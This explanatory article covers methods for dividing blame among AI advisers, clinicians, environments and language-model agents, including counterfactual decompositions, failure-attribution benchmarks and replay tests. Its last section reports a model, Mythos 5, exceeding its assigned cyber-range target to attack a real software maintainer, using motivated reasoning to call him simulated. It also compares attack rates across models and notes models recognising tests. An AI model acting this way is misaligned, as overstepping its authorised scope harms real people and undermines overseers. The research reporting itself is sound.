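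In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and chose ventilation, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 82%. This is the probability that the decision passes the but-for test, and there is an 18% chance that the treatment would have failed anyway. But giving vasopressors would also have changed the AI's later advice, the clinician's responses to it and the course of the patient's illness. A clinician held responsible for the decision at step 10 may reasonably ask how much of the 82% depended on the AI's later behaviour.

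The 82% may also overstate how well the alternative works. In its earlier sepsis experiments, the group defined the outcome as the patient's state at the step when the patient died in the original run. If the researchers scored this case the same way, some of the "successes" are patients who would have died a few steps later.

### Splitting the 82%

Let Y be 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails, let τ be the recorded history, and let a be the alternative action, vasopressors at step 10. The total counterfactual effect is

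TCFE = E[Y_a | τ] − Y(τ) = 0.82 − 0

To isolate the part that runs through decisions, the researchers imagine a strange history. The patient still gets ventilation at step 10, but from then on the AI and the clinician do whatever they would have done after vasopressors, as if they were reading another patient's chart. If Y_I is the outcome of this history, the total agent-specific effect is

ASE = E[Y_I | τ] − Y(τ) = 0.374

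The reverse state-specific effect compares the strange history with the full counterfactual. The later decisions are the same in both, so only the direct effect of the step-10 treatment on the patient differs:

rSSE = E[Y_I | τ] − E[Y_a | τ] = 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that TCFE = ASE − rSSE. The proof takes one line, because E[Y_I | τ] appears in both terms and cancels. In the example, the total effect is 0.374 + 0.446 = 0.82, with 45.6% of it running through later decisions and 54.4% through the patient's state. The 54.4% is still an effect of the clinician's choice. The 18% outside the total effect (1 − 0.82) includes what the disease would have done regardless of that choice.

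If we change the treatment but hold all later decisions at their recorded values, the resulting effect and the agent-specific effect often don't add up to the total effect. Suppose vasopressors save the patient only if the doctors follow up with a second dose, which they would do only after giving the first. Changing only the first treatment or only the later decisions doesn't save the patient, but changing both does. In this case, the theorem gives ASE = 0 and rSSE = −1, so the whole effect is attributed to the patient's state.

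That result depends on the order of subtraction. If we change the treatment first and the later decisions second, the whole effect goes to the decisions, and the calculation is just as correct. The 45.6% is therefore the agents' share when we attribute to the patient's state any effect that the two produce only together. Averaging the two orders seems fairer, and the researchers do this when they divide the agents' part.

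### The adviser's part and the clinician's

The researchers divide the 0.374 using the agent-specific effect, a quantity from their earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023). It compares the recorded history, the history with the alternative action, and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, the original treatment stays in place, the agent under study does what it would have done after the alternative action, and everyone else does what they did in the recorded history.

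An older tool, the path-specific effect, handles this case badly. One version blocks the change in the patient's condition, so a clinician who ignores the AI's advice and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical sees nothing new, and the effect through that clinician is always zero. Without the block, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors. In the 2023 experiments, the effect through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero at full trust.

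The agents' separate effects don't generally add up to their joint effect, and in the sepsis tests the two figures differed by up to 95%. The researchers therefore use the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. With two agents, the AI's share is

φ_AI = ½ · ASE(AI) + ½ · (ASE(both) − ASE(clinician))

Suppose the effect is 0.20 through the AI alone and 0.14 through the clinician alone. These two numbers are invented, but the joint effect of 0.374 is real. The AI's share is then ½ · 0.20 + ½ · (0.374 − 0.14) = 0.217, and the clinician's is ½ · 0.14 + ½ · (0.374 − 0.20) = 0.157. The shares add up to 0.374 and are 26.5% and 19.1% of the total effect.

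Those percentages match the ones implied by Triantafyllou and colleagues' discussion of blame, where they suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could not have been expected to predict its responses. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10, excluding the 26.5% that runs through the AI.

This use of the split is sensible but easy to misread. The AI's 26.5% covers only what it would have done after step 10. The AI also recommended ventilation at step 10, but that recommendation gets no share because it came before the action under study. To judge the recommendation, an investigator has to change it and calculate a new total, part of which will run through the clinician's decision to accept or override it. The AI in these simulations had learned from a slightly wrong model that underrated vasopressors, so the second calculation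 is worth doing.

### A planner that gets no share

The researchers also tested the method in a small grid world with a language model, Llama, as the planner. Two actors collect coloured objects from boxes and deliver them to locations of the same colour, following the planner's instructions on which object to take and where to go. On the way they cross corridors of coloured cells, where they lose points at random. An actor loses far fewer points if its object matches the corridor.

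In the recorded run, the planner told both actors to take pink objects. The second actor obeyed and lost 25 points in each of four pink cells. In the counterfactual, the second actor disobeys and takes a green object, and the planner responds by sending it to the green location. The table gives the second actor's corridor penalties, calculated from the paper's reward table without discounting or delivery rewards. The penalties for the green corridor are averages.

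| Object | Corridor | Cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Pink (what happened) | 100 | 0 |
| Green | Green (total effect) | 40 | +60 |
| Pink | Green (only the decisions change) | 160 | −60 |
| Green | Pink (only the object changes) | 280 | −180 |

The reverse state-specific effect is −160 − (−40) = −120, and the theorem gives −60 + 120 = 60, as it should. Adding the two one-sided changes would give −240, which has the wrong sign because the green corridor is a good route only for someone carrying a green object.

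The Shapley calculation assigns the entire agent-specific effect to the second actor and none to the planner. If the planner had not changed its instruction, the actor would presumably have carried the green object down the pink corridor, at a cost of 280 instead of 40. The planner's share is zero because it can affect the world only through the actors, and changing its instructions has no effect while the actors' moves are held at their recorded values. An auditor who looked only at the shares would therefore never find fault with a manager who only gives orders. When Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's original instruction instead of the actor's choice, the total effect was the same, and all of it ran through the actor's response.

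The method also divides the environment's part among individual steps, according to how much each one's noise explains. Let Δ = Y_I − Y_a be the difference whose average is the reverse state-specific effect. The share of the state at step k is

ψₖ = rSSE · (Var(Δ) before learning step k's noise − Var(Δ) after) / total Var(Δ)

The "before" figure already accounts for the noise at all earlier steps. In the sepsis case, step 13 gets nearly the whole share, because knowing how the patient would have been at that step removes almost all the uncertainty about the effect.

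However, this method measures how uncertain a step is, which can differ from how much it matters. In the green corridor, carrying the wrong object loses an extra 30 points on average in each of the four cells. But the variances of these extra losses are in the ratio 6:5:4:3, so, without discounting, the formula gives a third of the effect to one cell and a sixth to another. If the losses were fixed, the variance would be zero and the method would not divide the effect.

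### The assumption behind the numbers

All these figures require a causal model, and the data don't determine one. The researchers assume noise monotonicity. For each variable, they put the possible values in some order and require that more noise never moves the variable down that order:

if u₁ < u₂, then f(pa, u₁) ≤ f(pa, u₂)

Here pa stands for the variable's direct causes. In medicine, this is like ranking patients from frailest to hardiest and assuming the ranking is the same under every treatment. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that once the orders are fixed, the data determine every agent-specific effect.

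A simplified example shows how much the result can depend on the assumption. Suppose half of ventilated patients recover, whether doctors then follow plan A or plan B. Doctors always follow plan B after vasopressors, and 90% of those patients recover. One patient received ventilation and then plan A, and died.

Under noise monotonicity, the frailer half of patients die on plan A, and the same patients die on plan B. Changing only the doctors' later decisions therefore saves nobody, so the agent-specific effect is 0. After vasopressors, only the frailest 10% die, so four-fifths of the frailer half recover. The total effect is therefore 0.8, all of it through changes in the patient's body.

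In a second model, the two plans suit different people, and a separate coin toss determines whether a patient would recover on ventilation with plan B. Everything else stays the same. The total effect is still 0.8, but the agent-specific effect is now 0.5, so 62.5% of the total effect runs through the doctors' decisions and 37.5% through the body. Both models predict the same recovery rates for every treatment, so nobody could tell from hospital records which model is right.

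When a variable has more than two values, the order chosen for them also matters. The actor in the grid world lost 25 points per pink cell, the largest of three equally likely penalties for a matching object. The penalties for other objects are 30, 50 and 70. If the penalties are ordered by size, the actor would have lost 70 points per pink cell with a green object and the same bad luck. If the order is reversed for mismatched objects only, it would have lost 30. The designers know the first order is correct because they built the grid world that way. For a real process, one of the group's lemmas shows that a monotonic model can fit the data with any order.

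Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much a wrong order matters. In an experiment where six agents move through a graph, wrong orders often led to large errors. A complete reversal did little damage, as expected, because a reversed ranking still matches the same outcomes with each other. In the sepsis simulations, they tried five other random sets of orders, and the average trends stayed much the same. This stability is reassuring about averages over thousands of decisions, but it doesn't establish the split for one patient, and all five sets still assume monotonicity.

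One can instead calculate a range rather than a single number. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities among all models that meet certain constraints. One of these is counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can't switch to another unless the change of action made that other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* also allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. It then looks for policy changes that guarantee a chosen average return under every model still allowed, while altering as few actions as possible.

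A range reflects uncertainty better than a single number, but it depends on the constraints used to calculate it. Counterfactual stability would exclude the second model above, because switching from plan A to plan B leaves both probabilities at one half. The range would then leave out a patient for whom plan B would have worked better.

### Agents that react to what they see

The group's earlier work starts from the question of which actions caused an outcome. A clinician accepts advice at step 11 because of what the monitors show, and a different treatment at step 10 would have changed those readings. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* argues that existing definitions of actual causation neglect this dependence. The framework in its title covers several agents who each see only part of the state. Whatever an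 agent bases its decisions on is called its information state.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always uses the second if the water is not yet poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Changing the first act alone would not have saved the victim, so the but-for cause is the combination of poisoning the water at the first chance and leaving it alone at the second. It is odd to count leaving the water alone as part of the cause of a poisoning. Halpern's definition avoids this by holding the second act fixed as it actually happened, so that only the first act counts as the cause.

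Halpern's definition does worse in another example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. The definition counts the bodyguard as a cause of the death because the victim would live if the poison stayed in the wine and the antidote were moved there. But the assassin would have seen the antidote in the wine and poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

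The paper's own definition starts with a smallest set of changed actions that would together have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information under those changes, and otherwise it is only a circumstance. This gives the expected answer in both examples. But the definition covers only actions, so it can't hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone missed. If neither child reacts to the other, the two throws together count as the cause of the broken bottle.

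The researchers compared the definitions on lost or drawn games of Goofspiel, a card game played here by two teams of two. In games where the losing pair made 12 moves, usually at least two moves were parts of causes under Halpern's definition but circumstances under the new one. Correcting this kind of error and others changed the players' responsibilities by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

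### Lowering one's own share

The assassin example also shows a flaw in Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, in that planning a second murder attempt halves the responsibility for the first. An assassin who would have tried only once has a responsibility of 1, while one who would have tried again has 1/2, because two acts would have to change for the victim to live. An artificial agent that loses reward in proportion to its responsibility would therefore have a reason to prepare a backup plan for any harm it does.

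The 2022 paper removes this incentive by leaving an agent's own circumstances out of the count. If a cause contains |A| actions, m of them by the agent, and its circumstances contain |W| actions, w of them by the agent, the agent's share for that cause is

m / (|A| + |W| − w)

The persistent assassin's share is 1/(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The full method averages these shares over many causes, so an agent who could have prevented the outcome in several ways can receive more responsibility than one who had a single chance.

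Finding all the causes is slow because the number of combinations of changed actions grows very quickly. Triantafyllou and Radanovic search them as a tree, where each branch picks a time, an agent and a different action. Once a set of changes alters the outcome, the program skips every larger set that contains it, because a cause can't include unnecessary changes. It spends most of its time on branches that have already produced high responsibilities. In the card game Euchre with ten cards each, it found the exact answer within 420,000 simulated steps, whereas an exhaustive search can take more than 10 billion. Both searches were limited to combinations of at most four actions.

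Those tests gave the program the noise. When it had to infer the noise from the record, it drew ten possible versions and averaged the results. In three of the card games, more than 75% of runs came within 0.25 of the correct responsibilities, a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. More computing might not help, because a record may fit several versions of the noise that imply different responsibilities.

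### Planning with responsibility in mind

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) subtract the unavoidable part of a risk before dividing the rest among the agents. Suppose two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the time when it brakes. Neither brakes, so they crash.

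For each group of cars, the framework keeps that group's strategy and lets the others do their best to prevent the crash. The probability of a crash is 1 if both cars keep their strategies, 0.6 if only car 1 does, 0.2 if only car 2 does, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if neither does. The Shapley shares are

car 1: ½ · (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ · (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The remaining 0.12 is the risk that the ice would have caused a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is held responsible for it. Car 1 is more responsible because it was better able to stop.

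These shares are assigned to strategies, so they don't measure responsibility for a particular crash. If a car decides at random whether to brake, its responsibility is the same whether or not it brakes. The shares are therefore better suited to planning than to investigation, and Mu and Najib use them for planning. Each agent maximizes its expected payoff minus λ times its responsibility, and they show how to compute Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

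Suppose a car that brakes loses 3 points for the delay, and nothing else affects the payoffs except the penalty. Without the penalty, neither car brakes. With λ = 10, car 1 would lose 4.8 points for driving on if car 2 brakes and 6.4 if car 2 doesn't, so car 1 brakes. Car 2 would lose only 0.8 or 2.4 points for driving on, so it doesn't brake. The chance of a crash falls from 1 to 0.2. Car 2 would brake as well only if λ exceeded 37.5.

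Because responsibility depends on ability, an agent can also lower its share by becoming less able. If car 1 lets its brakes wear until it fails to stop 60% of the time, as car 2 does, the unavoidable risk rises from 0.12 to 0.36. When neither car brakes, car 1's responsibility falls from 0.64 to 0.32, and car 2's rises from 0.24 to 0.32. The designer could prevent this by including maintenance among the car's actions, so that worn brakes no longer count as an unavoidable condition like the ice.

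## Failed runs of language-model agents

When a team of language-model agents fails, the main evidence is a log that mixes the agents' decisions with what their tools and the web did. This makes the possible causes harder to examine separately than the brakes and the ice after a road accident.

Suppose three agents have to reserve a train seat for no more than €90. At step 1, a planner sends a searcher to look up fares. At step 2, the searcher finds a fast train for €80 and a slow one for €85, and picks the fast one. At step 3, a booker calls the reservation tool, which times out. The booker repeats the call at step 4, and it times out again. At step 5 the call goes through, but the fast train's price on the web page has risen to €95. The booker pays without checking the price, so the team fails.

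The seat would have cost €80 if the tool had responded at step 3, so the timeout passes the but-for test. The booker's failure to check the price at step 5 also passes, because after checking, it could have switched to the slow train, which still cost €85. The engineers need to know whether to repair the tool, retrain the booker, or do both.

### The decisive error

Most work on this problem starts from a definition in Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. A decisive error is a step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the investigator's task is to name the earliest one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write it as

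t* = min{t : Z(τ̃ₜ) = 1}

Here τ̃ₜ is the run in which a better action replaces the one at step t, the earlier steps stay the same, and the agents continue from there. Z is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

This is the but-for test applied to each step in turn, so it also fails when the outcome is overdetermined. If a team makes two independent mistakes and either alone would ruin the task, neither counts as decisive, because correcting one leaves the other.

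Choosing the earliest step also makes it easy to judge agents in hindsight. If the searcher had picked the slow train at step 2, the team would have succeeded, but the searcher had no sign at that point that the other fare was about to rise. Under a literal reading of the definition, even the planner could be at fault, for not ordering the slow train at step 1. A human reader would probably blame the booker at step 5.

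Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators can't check the counterfactual, because they don't have the ideal replacement action and can't rerun the agents. The paper instead counts a step as at fault if the action was wrong given what had happened so far, nobody corrected it later, and it contributed to the failure. Under this definition, the searcher is not at fault and more than one step can be, but someone still has to judge which steps contributed.

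### What a reader can find in the log

Who&When contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, some generated by an algorithm and others built by hand. People marked the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each log. Zhang's team then asked language models to find the marked steps. The best method found 8.77% of the steps in the logs from hand-built systems.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to twelve models. The best step accuracy was 52.38% on the algorithm-generated systems, whose runs average 9 steps, and 39.29% on the hand-crafted ones, whose runs average 29. The percentages for the hand-crafted systems are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used 28 runs, and the best score would be 11 correct answers. Finding the right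 agent is easier than finding the right step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.14% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in 35.71%.

Judges also do better with fuller logs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in an earlier benchmark when the log included the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs.

A high score on failure attribution may still have little to do with what caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. In their data, always blaming the final step, without reading the log, matches the label in 67% to 96% of cases. To find the decisive steps, they replayed each run's changes to the database and looked for the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right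 result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step, and on these the last-step rule did little better than chance.

In most of the other failures, the agent gave up when it could still have reached the goal. No step made the failure unavoidable, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent stopped, near the end of the run. The same problem arises when a plant dies because nobody watered it, since the gardener could have saved it on any of several days.

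Some benchmarks avoid disputed labels by using deliberately inserted errors. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, replays a successful run exactly up to some step and injects an error there. This has produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. The cause of each failure is known because the original run succeeded without the error.

But inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in another benchmark, ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Judges trained on these labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but lost up to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. A result from Zheng and colleagues may have a similar problem. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, and for one small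 model, the classifier found 47.62% of the marked steps in the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 14.29% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model's activations contain information about the error that its answers leave out. That may be true, but the classifier may also have learned where labels tend to fall.

### Can the surroundings be at fault?

Many of these methods can't attribute a failure to the environment. Jin and colleagues consider only the models' actions as possible causes. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which examines agents that search the web, instructs its judge never to select a tool's output as the cause. If the decisive evidence is in that output, the judge must choose either the message that called the tool or the one that misused the output. Yeh and colleagues count a failure to handle a tool's error as the agent's error.

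These rules help someone who can change only the agent. In the train example, they focus on the unchecked payment rather than a timeout that may happen again. But if the tool had been down all day and no other seller existed, the judge would still have to pick an agent to blame, and an engineer who trusted the answer would retrain agents that had done nothing wrong.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) distinguishes failures that start in the agent from those that start outside it. It classifies 1,593 failure records, 397 from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, as agentic (889), non-agentic (668) or mixed (36). The same symptom can belong to either of the first two categories. A failure is agentic if the agent keeps repeating a failed call and ignores the error message, but non-agentic if the agent sends a valid request to a service that has changed or gone down.

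People can apply this distinction fairly consistently. Two human coders scored 0.71 on a sample from GitHub and 0.79 on a sample from the papers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall proportions are less informative because they depend on how many records come from each source. Research papers mostly describe faulty planning and reasoning, while GitHub reports concentrate on tools and infrastructure. Li and colleagues also warn that people did not fully check the top-level labels for the papers.

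The method probably explains part of why there are so few mixed records. Before coding, the researchers split each report into episodes with a single fault, so a tool timeout that an agent then handles badly can become two records, one of each kind. Splitting is sensible for counting faults, but it leaves out how they combined, which the engineers in the train example need to know.

Another option is to exclude failures caused by the agent's surroundings. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) excludes runs that ended in infrastructure errors, which were only 3 of 792 first attempts because its test world is simulated. The problem is larger on the live web. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that changes to web pages can make test questions unusable, and reports that about 11.76% of its tasks failed to execute with one agent framework because of instability. If these count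 as failures, the agent is blamed for problems it didn't cause. But dropping every run that contains a timeout inflates the scores of agents that handle timeouts badly.

### Drawing one decision again

Replay is a more direct test, in which an investigator restores the run at some step, changes one thing, and lets the agents continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model, where each action depends on everything the agent has seen so far and each tool result is a separate variable. The investigator can resample an action from the same language model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another language model from that step onwards.

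Language models choose their actions partly at random, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Shah's basic method keeps the steps before step k as recorded, resamples step k, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and estimates how often the run fails, with a confidence interval.

Resampling a step also resamples every later step, which causes a problem. Suppose a run has three steps and only the decision at step 2 affects the outcome. The agent gets that decision wrong half the time, and got it wrong in the recorded run.

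| Step drawn again | Steps held as recorded | Reruns that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 100% |

Step 1 is irrelevant, but drawing it again seems to rescue half the runs, because the agent then also makes a new decision at step 2. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new draw still makes a reliable difference, which here is step 2. He calls this step the point of commitment. The method found the right step in an artificial model where Shah had planted the cause. When two steps cause a failure only together, he divides the effect between them by Shapley value, as in the sepsis case.

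Resampling an agent's decisions finds those that could easily have gone differently, but it misses a mistake the agent always makes. If a booking agent never checks prices, resampling its decisions changes nothing, so no step appears to matter. The result is the same as if a broken tool had made the failure unavoidable, so the agent wrongly appears blameless.

Live tools cause the opposite error. Suppose a tool times out on 20% of calls, a single timeout ruins the run, and the agent always makes the same sensible call. After a recorded timeout, resampling that step succeeds 80% of the time because the tool is called again too. Resampling later steps makes no difference, so the rule attributes the failure to the agent's call. Shah avoids this in his demonstrations by using mock tools with reproducible replies, and he leaves real tools with side effects outside the method's scope.

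Canale and Soulis deal with second chances by adding a placebo. They rerun the recorded step once with a corrected action and once with the agent's original action, continue five times from each, and calculate

causal repair = success rate with the corrected action − success rate with the original action

If four of five runs succeed after the correction and one of five succeeds with the original action, the correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. In the timeout example, the original action also succeeds about 80% of the time, so a correction that only repeats it does not raise the success rate.

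They used this score to test how well 13 models investigated 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model saw a failed run and could replace one action. The highest score was 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures, but it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs when it had to intervene to prevent them without knowing how the runs would end.

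The score measures whether a correction works, and Canale and Soulis note that this may not identify the earliest cause. An investigator can rescue a run by working around a broken tool, but that doesn't mean the agent's original call was a mistake. They also kept only failures in which the original action succeeded on at most 20% of reruns, and their environment is deterministic, so the test excludes random timeouts, which make a failure hardest to attribute.

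An investigator can combine several interventions to separate what the agent caused from what its surroundings caused, but no single intervention is enough. In the table, each tool call returns its recorded output unless the investigator replaces that output.

| What went wrong | Draw the agent's decision again | Force a better action | Replace the timeout with a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a chance slip | Often succeeds | Succeeds | Still fails |
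| The agent always makes this mistake | Still fails | Succeeds | Still fails |
| The tool timed out and there was no way round it | Still fails | Still fails | Succeeds |
| The tool timed out and the agent never tries the backup | Still fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the last row, both the timeout and the agent's failure to use the backup are but-for causes. Once replay has established this, the remaining question is whether the agent was supposed to use the backup.

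### Checking that the replay matches the run

How much a replay can show depends on how accurately it restores the state of the run. In the November 2026 position paper *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers who blame something in an agent's history should run the counterfactual and show that their replay is accurate. Many researchers define causes by what would have happened otherwise, then ask a judge to imagine it. Two language-model coders reviewed 41 papers on agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working state in the middle of a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

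Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example of how reading finished runs can mislead. ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs, tests whether agents obey harmful instructions hidden in what they read. Replies from online services carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but this doesn't show that agents trust these replies too much, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks had put the instructions there. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between services and other routes.

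They also tested replay itself. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed list of correct actions. Five restored copies of a state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, the copies matched the original continuation in all 24 states.

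The copies were identical but all wrong, so an investigator who compared them only with each other would have thought the replay was perfect. Comparing final results wouldn't have helped either, because the fixed actions included retries and every run ended the same way. No language model took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's decisions.

Under the proposed standard, researchers should restore the state, change only the part of the history that their explanation names, and let the same agent continue. They could repair an earlier error, insert one, attribute the same text to a different speaker, or replace the history with neutral text of the same length. They should also publish a replay certificate, which states how closely an unedited restored run matches the original. Alternatively, they could use a method that others have validated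 on cases where interventions were carried out.

How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the claim. Investigators need a replay that reproduces the run exactly, including its random events, to say what would have happened in that particular run. If they only want to say how often such runs fail, restored and original runs need only have similar distributions of outcomes. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a company's servers, because the same input can produce different outputs even at the least random setting. For many commercial agents, investigators can therefore estimate failure rates but can't determine what would have happened in a particular run.

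Editing the history can also create a situation that could never arise. Suppose an investigator deletes the €95 purchase from the booker's log but leaves the ticket in the account. The booker sees a ticket it has no record of buying, and its confusion is weak evidence of what it would have done without the mistake. To measure the whole effect of the purchase, the investigator has to go back to a point before it or change both the log and the account.

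### When the outside world has moved on

Suppose the reservation tool was down all Monday, and the investigators rerun the team on Thursday, when it works. The agents now succeed from any step, so any correction appears to have saved the run. The placebo, which repeats the original actions, shows that the correction made no difference, because those actions also succeed on Thursday. But a repair score of zero doesn't show that the agents were not at fault. On Monday they may have ignored a second ticket seller that was working, and Thursday's rerun can't test whether using it would have saved the run, because they no longer need it.

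If the train has sold out by Thursday, no correction leads to a seat, so a mistake that was decisive on Monday looks harmless. Using Monday's recorded tool replies solves only part of the problem, because there is no recorded reply if the corrected booker looks up a train that no agent looked up on Monday.

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the history of the world separate from the history of the agent. It simulates six cities in which traffic, weather and opening hours change on a fixed timetable, whatever the agent does. A separate log stores each query, reply and action with its time and a reference to the state of the world at that moment. Investigators can therefore look up what the agent saw and what another query would have returned.

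The benchmark includes pairs of tasks that start with the same state and request, but conditions change in only one of them. For example, the restaurant that suits a group of friends becomes unavailable while another extends its hours. Across nine models, performance fell by 70.3% in one changing setting and 79.3% in another.

Since the pairs differ only in what the world does, changes in the world are a but-for cause of the additional failures. Zhou and colleagues still attribute many of these failures to the agents, which didn't look for new information after the world had changed. This seems fair, because the researchers had checked that the agents' tools would reveal the relevant changes. An agent that had no way of learning that the restaurant had closed would be much less to blame.

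The fixed timetable makes the comparison clean, but it leaves out changes that agents cause. For example, a booking agent can't take the last table, because events never depend on what the agent does. The clock also advances when the agent acts, so an agent that wastes steps meets more changes than a quick one and is responsible for part of what looks like bad luck.

Agents often inherit the results of earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents built on the earlier fixes. By that comparison, 48% of the later failures were due to the inherited code. A judge who read only the last agent's log would have blamed that agent for most of those failures.

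### An inquiry into a real incident

After a real incident, investigators have to build a copy of the world because nobody has a complete archive of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which it describes as controlled networks that mimic real systems. During one of these tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned target and tried to attack a real software project and its maintainer. It stated that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

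Much of a cyber range is simulated, so one obvious explanation for the model's behaviour is that it may have lacked the information that this person was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation in October.

On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far, because the full log is too long for it to process. The researchers summarized the original log up to just before the attack, then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate copies, they asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone. A simulator without internet access supplied all the tool replies, based on the original records, so the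 copies could not affect anyone.

Once about four pieces of missing information were added, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every observed copy, so the missing information was not a but-for cause of the attack, at least in the copies. An explicit instruction not to attack made much more difference, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 copies that included one. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

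The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would leave the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewards finishing the task too strongly. They had no access to the training details, however, and describe their evidence for this as indirect.

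The researchers then varied the model instead of its information. They gave eight models the same 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each attempted a similar attack on an outsider.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for not completing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
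| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios can't by themselves explain why the scores ranged from 0% to 60%. They do, however, partly explain some of the low scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, and it might well have scored higher with fewer obstacles.

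Another reason the zero for Opus 5.5 is uncertain is that newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that the scenarios were a test of their behaviour, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models attacked less because they were better behaved or because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the tool replies were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the copies of the original incident.

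In July, Mythos 5 wrongly said that its target was simulated. That excuse becomes true in a simulated copy, so an attack there is weaker evidence of what the model would do to a real person. The researchers still recommend taking such attacks seriously, because models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not. The simulator also cannot show how the real maintainer would have replied or what the model would have done next.

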